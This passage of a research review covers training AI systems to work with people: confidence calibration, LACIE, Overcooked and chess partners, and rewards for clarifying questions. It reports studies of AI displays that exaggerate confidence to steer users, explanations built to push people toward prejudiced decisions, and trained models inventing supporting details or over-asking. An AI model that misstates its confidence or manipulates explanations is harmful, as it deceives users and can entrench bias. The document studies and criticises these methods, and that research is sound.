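If the model and the person are both at least as confident in one case as in another, the disease must be at least as likely in the first case. When this condition holds, some policy that trusts higher confidence more is the best policy overall. If the condition fails by a small amount, the best policy of this kind falls short of the best overall by at most an amount proportional to the failure.

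To meet the condition, the system asks for the doctor's impression first and then displays the frequency for that cell, so the doctor sees 55%, 25%, 35% or 85%. The doctor's best policy is now to treat when the displayed number is above 50%. This is multicalibration, meaning calibration within each of several groups, here the levels of the person's own confidence. Each displayed number is accurate for the cases it applies to. This method requires the person to commit to a view before seeing any help, and the developer to have enough past cases at every level of confidence.

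The evidence from people is more limited than the theory. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked at existing records of 471 Americans doing the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The cities task came closest to meeting the condition, with a single violation. It was also the only task on which people with advice outperformed the advice alone, measured across all possible cut-offs. The income task had the worst violations. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution.

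Their later card game tested the repair on a fourth group of players, who saw the same biased cards as the worst-fitting group but with confidence realigned using data from 302 other people. The largest violation of the condition fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players' final guess was the best one about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence of improvement was strong for players whose first guess was the best one and weak for the rest.

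That is far less than the 15 points or more that came from changing which cards people saw, which no developer can do. Alignment may not explain all of that larger difference, either. In the worst-fitting group, the visible cards pulled players' guesses towards the AI's estimate, so the AI contradicted them less often and had fewer chances to correct them. The researchers calculated that the best score a sensible player could get hardly differed between groups.

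*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can also use perfect alignment to find the best policy faster. On data from two studies of people, where only a weaker version of alignment held, a learner that assumed perfect alignment still had lower expected losses than one that didn't.

### Putting a listener inside the reward

A language model conveys confidence through tone and detail as well as percentages, so there is no single number to adjust. The developer can instead train the model on what its words lead someone to believe. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, did this with two models, a speaker that answers questions and a simulated user, which they call the listener, that accepts or rejects the answers:

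1. The speaker writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions.
2. A program deletes the answer itself from each text, leaving a placeholder. The listener estimates the chance that it would accept the answer from how the rest sounds. Without the deletion, the listener tends to judge from its own knowledge.
3. A comparison with the recorded right answer ranks each text, as in the table below.
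4. A method called direct preference optimization adjusts the speaker so that higher-ranked texts become more probable than lower-ranked ones for the same question. About 14,000 such pairs were enough.

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | best | middle |
| Answer is wrong | worst | best |

In a test with people, five annotators accepted or rejected answers from the model before and after training, presented as a teammate's answers in a trivia game. The analysis left out questions whose answers the annotators already knew. Accepted wrong answers fell from 32 to 17, while accepted right answers went from 31 to 30. By subtraction, the annotators judged 41 of 79 answers correctly before training and 54 of 78 after. The two models were right equally often, so the gain came from how the trained model phrased its answers.

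The human test of LACIE was small, with only five annotators, and it compared the trained model only with one without LACIE training. A fairer comparison, with models trained on correctness alone, used a simulated listener, and LACIE separated right from wrong answers better than those models did. LACIE also made the smallest speaker model decline to answer 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, though no training example contained a refusal.

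The reward checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize invented supporting details. Before training, one model supported a correct date for Pearl Harbor by claiming to remember reading about it in school. After training, its explanation was "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want to work with a model that behaves this way.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a reader's forecast instead of a yes-or-no decision. A model is linguistically calibrated, by their definition, if its text enables the reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Meta's Llama 2 7B and had another model summarize them, with confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten name the same band, the summary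 might give that band 90%. Training on these summaries taught the model to write such statements. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each paragraph $z$ by

$$\log f(x,z)_y,$$

where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that a reader of $z$ gives to $y$, the right answer to question $x$. The reader during training was a pair of small networks, one that lists the answers mentioned in the paragraph and one that assigns each a probability.

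The reward is the negative log-loss of the reader's confidence. Suppose the model's favoured answer is right 60% of the time and there is one alternative. A paragraph that leaves the reader 60% confident in the favoured answer earns −0.67 on average, and one that leaves them 90% confident earns −0.98, so overclaiming lowers the average reward.

Crowdworkers then read paragraphs and made forecasts, with instructions to ignore what they already knew. Their forecasts were significantly better calibrated, and at least as accurate, when the paragraphs came from this model rather than from a version trained for factual accuracy. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to scientific questions and to short biographies, a task the model had never trained on. Some of the extra accuracy in the biographies came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

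Both human tests measured whether people who had no knowledge of their own to add could filter a model's answers. They are good evidence that training can make a model's confidence readable, but they don't show whether someone who knows the subject would combine that confidence well with their own judgement.

The reward does not guarantee honest wording, because it depends on what the reader ends up believing. If the training reader subtracted ten percentage points from every stated probability, the highest-scoring paragraph would state 70% when the true probability was 60%. Band and colleagues' reader mostly extracts the stated numbers, so accurate statements score best. A developer who replaced it with a realistic model of a sceptical user would get the same exaggeration that Vodrahalli and colleagues deliberately trained their model to produce.

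Later work differs on whether a model's expressions of uncertainty should fit the model or the person. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) aims for wording that faithfully reflects the model's own uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models must imitate human ways of expressing uncertainty to some degree for people to understand and trust what they express, and that most research overlooks the biases in how people communicate doubt. A later section covers methods that reward the outcome of a whole conversation.

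### The honesty objection

A display that shows 80% confidence on cases where the model is right 70% of the time gives the user false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead the user, and write that the method isn't suitable for practical use. According to Stanford HAI, Zou defends the approach by arguing that calibrated advice can't prevent mistakes if it's so vague that people ignore it.

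That defence concerns the average user. Exaggerating the model's confidence helps people who misread confidence at the expense of people who read it properly. Someone who is right on 75% of the cases where the model is right on 70%, and who takes the displayed number at face value, would correctly keep their own answer if shown 70%. If shown 80%, they would wrongly switch to the model's answer and lose five correct decisions in every hundred such cases.

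Overstating confidence also stops working on anyone who learns the rule, since a person who knows that 80% means 70% can ignore the AI as before. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that people react more strongly than that. Participants identified American cities from photos with help from an AI that was always 70% accurate, while people working alone were 65.1% accurate. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, the 126 participants weren't told whether their AI's confidence matched its accuracy. In the second, another 126 participants were told at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback on ten practice photos.

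| Average confidence displayed | Gain in accuracy, people not told | Gain in accuracy, people told |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem without being told. When told, 74% recognized it, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of the right ones, though the predictions were as accurate as those other participants received. As a result, their gain barely improved. The warning may have been too strong, because its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

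The results for people who weren't told conflict with those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, where exaggeration helped. The most likely reason is the quality of the advice. When an AI is 20 points better than the person, following it more is nearly always right, but when it is only 5 points better, the extra reliance adds many wrong answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations predicted a gain of 3.1 points from tuning when the advice was 85% accurate, but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. The simulations kept the model of human behaviour fixed, so they don't show how much performance would suffer if a developer misjudged how people behave.

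The confidence an AI displays can also change people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence drifted towards the AI's, and for those who were already overconfident, an even more confident AI widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. An overly cautious AI can improve people's calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original confidence, which was too low for its accuracy, and their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. Calibration didn't improve among people who saw properly calibrated confidence, which was mostly near certainty, or among people who saw only the AI's labels. Classification accuracy rose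 by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups, so the cautious display made people's confidence less extreme but didn't make them better at recognizing cells than the other groups. A display optimized for the immediate decision could therefore leave people worse at judging their own ability.

In this section's first example, instead of exaggerating, the system could state that the model is right on 70% of cases like this one and people are right on 60%. Both numbers are true, they let the person make the comparison that the exaggeration was meant to force, and they stay useful to someone who knows how the system works.

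### The same method with another target

Someone who has a model of how people respond to a signal can use it for whatever goal they choose. Li and Yin (2024) demonstrated this with explanations instead of confidence in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They studied the common kind of explanation that scores how much each feature of a case contributed to the recommendation. They trained a network on the decisions of 272 people to predict a person's choice from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were correct 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

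They then chose a target decision for each case, started from random scores, and adjusted them until the network predicted that a person would make that decision. The only constraint was that the scores had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation. The procedure did not use the AI model, so the "explanation" contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

The benign version's target was an estimate of the best answer that combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgement. Accuracy rose significantly on three of four tasks compared with standard explanations. The hostile version's targets were prejudiced. On the income task, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman, and on the criminal records task it was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "won't" for every white one. On both tasks, the gap between groups in false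 positive judgements grew significantly, although everyone received the same AI predictions. On a third task, spotting biased text, the gap in the rate of missed cases grew.

Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones, whether the manipulation was meant to help or to harm. Li and Yin conclude that companies need to protect records of how people respond to AI, because anyone who holds them can train a system to manipulate explanations. Falsified confidence scores are easier to catch than manipulated explanations. An auditor with enough outcomes can count how often the cases marked 80% turned out right, but needs access to the model to check an explanation.

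## Training partners for games and shared tasks

A tuned confidence score affects one decision at a time, but when two cooks share a kitchen, each step one takes changes what the other should do next, and the goal is to maximize their combined output. Researchers train AI partners for such tasks mostly in games, where a program can score millions of rounds. Both players receive the same points, and this shared score takes the place of the team loss.

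### Why practice against copies isn't enough

The standard method is self-play, in which an AI learns by playing with copies of itself. It has produced programs that beat the best people at games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why that success may not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, the AI prepares for the strongest reply, so a person's mistake only helps it, but in a cooperative game its plan depends on getting that reply. The paper gives an example of a move that earns 8 points if the partner answers well and 1 if the partner doesn't. Suppose another move earns 5 whatever the partner does. The first move is better only if the partner answers well more than four times in seven. Self-play teaches the first move because a fully trained copy always answers well. With a person who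 answers well half the time, that move earns 4.5 on average, less than the 5 from the other move.

Even skilled partners can fail to coordinate if they follow different customs. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass on either side, as long as both follow the same custom. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once two copies of a program have settled on a custom, neither gains by trying another one alone, so training stops producing new experience. In their small test game, two players score by stepping onto different green squares. One training run may produce a red player that goes up and a blue one that goes down, and another run may produce the reverse. If both customs are equally common, half of the pairs made up of a red and a blue player from separate runs will head for the same square. The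 customs can also be impossible to guess. Programs trained together on the card game Hanabi used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

### Learning from recorded cooks

Carroll and colleagues tested a remedy in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it to earn the team 20 points. The five kitchens require different kinds of coordination, such as moving around each other in a narrow ring or passing onions over a counter.

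The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a clone, a small network that predicts a person's next action from the state of the kitchen, and the other half to train a second clone for testing. They trained the AI by reinforcement learning with the first clone as its partner. When they used the clone from the start, the AI often learned to let it do all the work, so in most kitchens they began with self-play, pairing the AI with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone.

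Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one of three AIs. The AI trained with the clone scored higher than both self-play methods in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Overall, it beat plain self-play (p = 0.01) and a version that trained several AIs together (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, some incomplete and some in which people seemed more interested in testing the AI than in cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over plain self-play was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

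In one kitchen, the self-play AI used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it usually kept to one direction and collided with people until they gave way. The clone-trained AI used both pots and often adapted to the person's route. In the two kitchens where the clone-trained AI had no clear advantage, the clone predicted people's behavior poorly.

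These are gains over an ordinarily trained partner, the third baseline in the first section. In a two-player game, a pair of copies is the equivalent of the model alone, and in the simulations such pairs generally scored higher than any AI could with a clone. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with AI partners, and the scores were also generally lower than when AIs played with each other.

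### What people think the AI is trying to do

Real people adapted to the self-play AIs, for example by learning to keep out of a route that one of them always took. A clone can't adapt, so an AI trained with a clone can't learn to make use of people's adaptation. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fire that takes both an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out. If the AI assumes that the person will go to the hydrant, which is nearer, whatever the AI does, it has to make the long trip to the extinguisher. If the person watches where the AI goes, the AI can head for the hydrant and let the person get the extinguisher.

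Their model of the person updates a belief about the AI's goal $g$ after each of its moves $a_i$ in situation $s_i$:

$$P(g\mid \text{moves so far})\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_i \pi(a_i\mid s_i,g).$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that someone with goal $g$ would make that move, and the researchers estimated it from records of real players. Suppose the person starts out thinking the AI is equally likely to be heading for a star or a triangle. If the AI makes a move that 80% of players heading for the star would make, but only 30% of those heading for the triangle, the person's belief that it is heading for the star rises to 73%. A second such move raises it to 88%. An AI trained with this simulated person learns which moves reveal its goal.

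In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 rounds on an eight-by-eight grid with one of five AIs. They earned points when both players reached the same type of goal, and they couldn't communicate. The AI trained on the belief model did significantly better than all the others, including one trained with a clone that ignored the AI's intentions (p < 0.0001). In an earlier experiment, 300 other people watched the moves of one of four AIs, two of them ordinary and two trained to make their goals obvious. People who watched an ordinary AI identified its goal only 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The goals of the other two were easier to identify, so some of the benefit of training on the belief model may come from clearer signals and not from a precise model of beliefs.

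### Chess partners for weaker players

Sometimes the AI is far better than its teammate and has to leave positions that the teammate can handle. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) studied this in chess, with programs in both roles. The weak player was Maia, a network trained to imitate people at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The benchmark for the strong player was Leela, an open-source engine of superhuman strength.

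"Designing Skill-Compatible AI" uses two chess formats in which each side has a strong and a weak player. In tag team, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and they can't consult. In hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that he often picks weaker moves in this format because they suit his partner better.

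The researchers built the strong partner in three ways:

- The tree partner searches through future positions using only Maia's predictions and evaluations.
- The look-ahead partner simulates the next two moves in tag team, averages the chance of winning over the four possible results of the coin flips, and picks the best move. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
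- The retrained partner starts from Leela's network and continues training on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

Each partner then teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how the tag-team versions did against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
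|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three partners lose badly to Leela in ordinary chess but outperform it as teammates. In tag team, the look-ahead partner's own moves reduced its side's chance of winning by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But Maia's moves reduced that chance by only 3.37 points on average when it played with the look-ahead partner, compared with 4.21 when it played with Leela.

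Much of that difference comes from setting traps for the weak player on the other side. A version of the look-ahead partner that only tried to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its own Maia scored 57.0%. An assistant with no opponent could benefit only from helping its partner, so 57.0% is the better guide to how much this training could help a team at work.

### Partners tuned to the wrong person

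Hamade and colleagues also paired the chess partners built for the weakest Maia with a Maia trained on stronger players. Three of the six combinations of partner and format scored below 50%, so plain Leela would have been the better teammate. The worst, the retrained partner in hand and brain, scored 37.5%. The researchers suspect that these partners took risks to set traps that stronger players don't fall for. Partners built for the stronger Maia scored between 51% and 57% with the weaker one.

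A teammate's style mattered as well as its skill. When paired with a conventional chess engine weakened to Maia's level, the look-ahead and retrained partners built for Maia both scored 44%. Differences between individual players lowered scores less. The look-ahead partner relied on a generic Maia of similar rating when paired with 23 networks, each trained to imitate one player. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was significantly ahead in 18 of 23 cases. None of these tests included human players.

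Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations. Each figure is the average team score over 10,000 grids:

| Simulated person | AI trained by self-play | AI trained with a clone | AI trained on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play AI | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clone that ignores the AI's goal | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Clone that infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The clone-trained AI did worst of the three with a highly skilled partner, and the belief-trained AI did worse than the clone-trained one when the simulated person ignored the AI's intentions. Even a small mismatch between the AI's model of its partner and the actual partner can cause serious problems if the AI relies heavily on that model. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that calculated its moves from one clone's predictions, then paired it with a second clone trained on games from the same group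 of people. The two often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing.

### Variety instead of human data

One way to prepare an AI for unfamiliar people is to train it with many kinds of partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 AI players of the game Overcooked by self-play from different random starting points, so that they developed different customs. The researchers saved copies of each player from the beginning, middle and end of training, to include both beginners and experts, and then trained a new AI with all the copies. If $S(\pi,\rho)$ is the expected score when an AI $\pi$ plays with a partner $\rho$, self-play maximizes $S(\pi,\pi)$, while this method maximizes the average of $S(\pi,\rho_j)$ over the saved partners $\rho_j$.

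In games with 114 people, this AI scored higher than AIs trained by self-play or with a human clone (p < 0.001), and people preferred it. When it was trained without half-trained partners, it delivered 4.7 soups per game with a human clone instead of 10.6. However, the clones used to train the comparison AI learned from only five recorded games per kitchen. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the clone learned from about 136,000 human decisions, and the AI trained with it performed about as well as the one trained with varied partners.

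*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to follow different customs. In one kitchen, 25 people scored higher with the resulting AI than people did on average with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

Training in varied kitchens can also help. Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play might work better if one AI had to learn many kitchens, because habits that suit only one kitchen would be useless in the others. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Their AI trained only with itself, but it scored higher with people than an AI trained with varied partners, and people rated it best on cooperation. So self-play fails partly because the AI trains in a single setting.

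In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI with a variety of partners and environments. They also trained it to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires predicting what its partner will do. In a test they reported in November 2026, 73 people each played with six AIs in one of two kitchens. The new AI had the highest average score, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained specifically on the one in use. It also adapted to its partner's skill, adding its onion to the nearest pot when the partner was well trained and tending to finish a soup by itself when the partner was a beginner.

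Each person played only one short game with each AI, so the test couldn't show whether teams improve with practice. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people got better at Overcooked from game to game, while people playing with an AI stayed at about the same level, even as they took on more of the deliveries.

### When the AI doesn't know the goal

Training partners can differ in skill and habits but share the same goal, which may leave an AI unprepared for people with other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that offers onion and tomato soups, and a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An AI trained by Strouse and colleagues' method still added onions to the tomato soup, which made it worthless. Its training partners had all learned to maximize the same score.

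An assistance game builds this uncertainty into the training. The person and the AI share a score that depends on a goal only the person knows, so the AI has to infer the goal from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to building houses in Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person and the AI earn a point for a block in the right place and lose one for a block in the wrong place, so the AI should place a block only when it is more than 50% sure the place is right. It can dig out a foundation as soon as the person has outlined it, but it needs more evidence to place the decorations.

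Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here because the AI's early blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an AI could gain by keeping the person from building. In their method, AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts the person's next action, and a search program uses both predictions to compare possible moves.

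The method also needs a simulated builder to train with. Real people finished 25% of a house in three minutes. In the same time, simulated builders trained only to score well finished about 80%, and a clone trained to imitate people finished 9%. A blend, which searches for good moves but stays close to what the clone would do, finished 26%. Training with blended builders produced the best assistants, and training with the unrealistically efficient ones produced the worst. With a blended builder, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

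Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating AI and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections: when a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the same training for chatbots, with a language model playing the user. That would be a harder test, because each person in the Minecraft study had a complete blueprint to follow, while people who ask a chatbot for help are often still working out what they want.

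## Rewarding language models for the outcome of a whole conversation

Someone who asks a chatbot for "a report on last quarter's sales" may leave most of what they want unsaid. Ordinary training pushes the chatbot to guess and write two pages rather than ask what the report is for.

### Why the guess wins

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read a conversation and two possible next replies, and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Raters judge the next reply without seeing how the conversation would have continued. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer a complete answer that assumes too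 much over a clarifying question, which looks unfinished.

Suppose half the people who ask for the sales report want a one-page summary and half want a breakdown by region. The right report is worth 1 to the user. Reading the wrong one and sending a correction subtracts 0.3, and answering a short question subtracts 0.1. A rater gives any full report 0.8 and a question 0.3.

| Conversation | Sum of the rater's scores | Value to the user |
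|---|---|---|
| Report, guessed right | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Report, guessed wrong, then the right one | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Question, then the right report | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Guessing is worth 0.85 on average and asking is worth 0.9, but the rater scores the guess far above the question. Adding up the scores over the conversation makes this problem worse, because the conversation that served the user worst gets the highest total.

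Asking isn't always better. If the guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong guess loses $w$ and answering a question loses $q$, the assistant should ask when

$$q < (1-p)\,w.$$

In the example, 0.1 is less than 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If 80% of people wanted the summary, the right-hand side would be 0.06 and the assistant should just write it. Users don't always notice a wrong guess, such as an assumption buried in a program, and then $w$ is much larger.

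### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for how the conversation turns out. If $t$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, and $g$ is the user's goal, the reply's reward is the expected score of the finished conversation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(t+\text{future}\mid g)\big].$$

The method estimates this by looking ahead:

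1. The assistant drafts several replies to the user's latest message.
2. For each reply, a simulated user that knows the goal continues the conversation with the assistant for up to two more turns. It does this three times per reply, because a conversation can go several ways.
3. A formula scores each continuation. It adds a task score, such as the share of tests a program passes, to another language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1. It then subtracts a penalty for length, up to a maximum of 1. In the coding task, every 1,000 tokens (word fragments) take away 0.5.
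4. The average of the three scores is the reply's reward.
5. Direct preference optimization, the fine-tuning method from the LACIE study, trains the model on the ranking of the replies. The first exchange after the best reply then joins the conversation, and the process moves on to the next message.

The training data came from 500 simulated conversations for each of three tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, learned from these conversations and, in a second stage, took part in the simulations itself.

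In one example, the simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. The untrained model wrote the code at once, converting everything to lower case and dropping common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The user corrected it, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked which splitting method to use and how to handle errors, and its program passed every test. Wu and colleagues then compared ways of scoring the two first replies. The premature code got the higher helpfulness rating. Both replies got a task score of zero, because one program was wrong and the other reply contained no program. The question scored slightly higher when ratings for length and interactivity were added, and much higher when the scoring looked ahead to the rest of the conversation.

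The tests used programming problems, hard mathematics problems, and articles from Medium that the simulated user wanted to reproduce. Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, and with the original when it was told to ask questions and offer suggestions.

| | Similarity to the target article | Programs passing tests | Mathematics answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
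| Original, told to be proactive | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained with look-ahead rewards | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The reported average gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative to the second row, and the absolute gains were 2 to 4 points. Even if the test included all 600 programming and 200 mathematics problems that Wu and colleagues drew on, these gains are barely larger than their standard errors. It is more reassuring that all three are in the same direction. The interactivity rating rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents, but the training also rewarded that rating, among other things.

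Training also made the model ask for clarification too often. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on programming and tested it on reading questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

In the human study, 201 people on Mechanical Turk wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Among those using the trained model, 57% rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of those using the original. The trained model's users were also 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than the original's. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". People worked 15.6% faster with the trained model than with the version given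 proactive instructions. But participants graded their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have found them better.

### Learning when to ask

Zhang, Knox and Choi look only one exchange ahead. Their training questions came with answers from several annotators, who had often read the same question differently. Each distinct answer stands for a simulated user who wanted that answer. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the clarifying question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If there is a tie, the direct answer is preferred.

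Suppose 60% of the people who ask a question about football mean soccer and the rest mean the American game. If the model knows both answers, answering for soccer scores 0.6 on average and asking which game they mean scores 1. If it knows only the soccer answer, both choices score 0.6, and the tie goes to answering directly. The model therefore learns not to ask when it couldn't use the reply.

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on 1,960 questions with three small base models. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. Models that always asked scored between 32.8 and 36.5 after this training. The same models scored 4 to 6 points lower when trained with an off-the-shelf reward model that had learned from ratings of single replies.

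The size of these scores is somewhat suspect because the simulated user knew the expected answer. The test counted its reply as a failure if it contained that answer, but the reply could still narrow the possibilities, which a real person asking the question usually couldn't do. On questions with only one right answer, the Llama 3 model scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked a question first, though there was nothing to clarify. The comparison between training methods is fairer because both used the same simulated user.

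A version that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so on 57% of questions and scored 29.1, compared with 24.8 for answering directly and 36.5 for always asking. The equivalent Llama 2 version was only slightly better than random choice at identifying which questions people considered ambiguous (53.7% correct against 52.1%). It was better at identifying when its own direct answer would be enough (61.9% against 55.4%).

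Rewarding a model for results seems to teach it more than having it imitate good conversations. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 0.65 on writing tasks, up from 0.50. The same model fell to 0.46 when it was fine-tuned on synthetic example conversations instead.

A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains a critic, a model that scores each step and has access to information the assistant doesn't have. On collaborative programming and web design tasks, this raised success and win rates by 6 points over other multi-turn training methods. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) needs no separately trained critic. It rewards each question by the logarithm of how many times more likely the right answer becomes after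 the reply. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, and if it doesn't change, the reward is zero. *SpeakRL* (2025) also uses separate rewards for when and what to ask, because a reward for the final result may not be enough, and reports higher success with shorter conversations.

### Charging the assistant for the user's effort

When an agent works on a long task, each question it asks interrupts the user. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalized agents for these interruptions. They gave the agent vague versions of precise software and research tasks, and gave the precise versions to a simulated user whom the agent could question. Each simulated user had one of 20 preferences, such as wanting all questions at the start.

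The reward starts with success on the task. The agent loses 0.1 for a question the user can't answer and 0.5 for one that would require the user to read code or documentation. It gains 0.05 if every question was easy, and there are similar terms for following the user's preference. If full success scores 1, a question that makes the user do research increases the expected reward only if it raises expected success by more than 0.5. The formula keeps the total between 0 and 1, so an agent that fails completely gets no penalty for burdening the user.

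These are the results for finding which functions in a program need changing, from a vague request:

| | Task score | Only easy questions asked | User's preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (36 billion parameters) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on task success alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

Training on task success alone improved the agent's work but made it worse at following people's preferences. Adding the other two rewards fixed this problem with almost no loss in task performance. On the research tasks, the agent trained with all three rewards scored slightly higher than the agent trained on success alone (26.6 against 25.5). Sun, Zhou and colleagues then ran a study with real users and found that training improved users' satisfaction with the agent on coding tasks.

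### Leaving the decisions to the person

An assistant can also avoid guessing by stopping when it would otherwise have to. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to code completion, where the assistant suggests the next piece of a program as the person types. The method aims to increase the person's empowerment, meaning how much their next action affects what happens later. Typing predictable text gives the person little influence, so the assistant should write that text and stop when the person has a real choice to make.

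No one has to rate anything. The method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and finds the longest continuation that a language model $\hat\pi$ considers likely enough:

$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta\,\}.$$

The assistant learns to suggest exactly those tokens and then stop. With $\eta=4$, the value used in the human study, the continuation can keep going as long as its total probability stays above 1/16.

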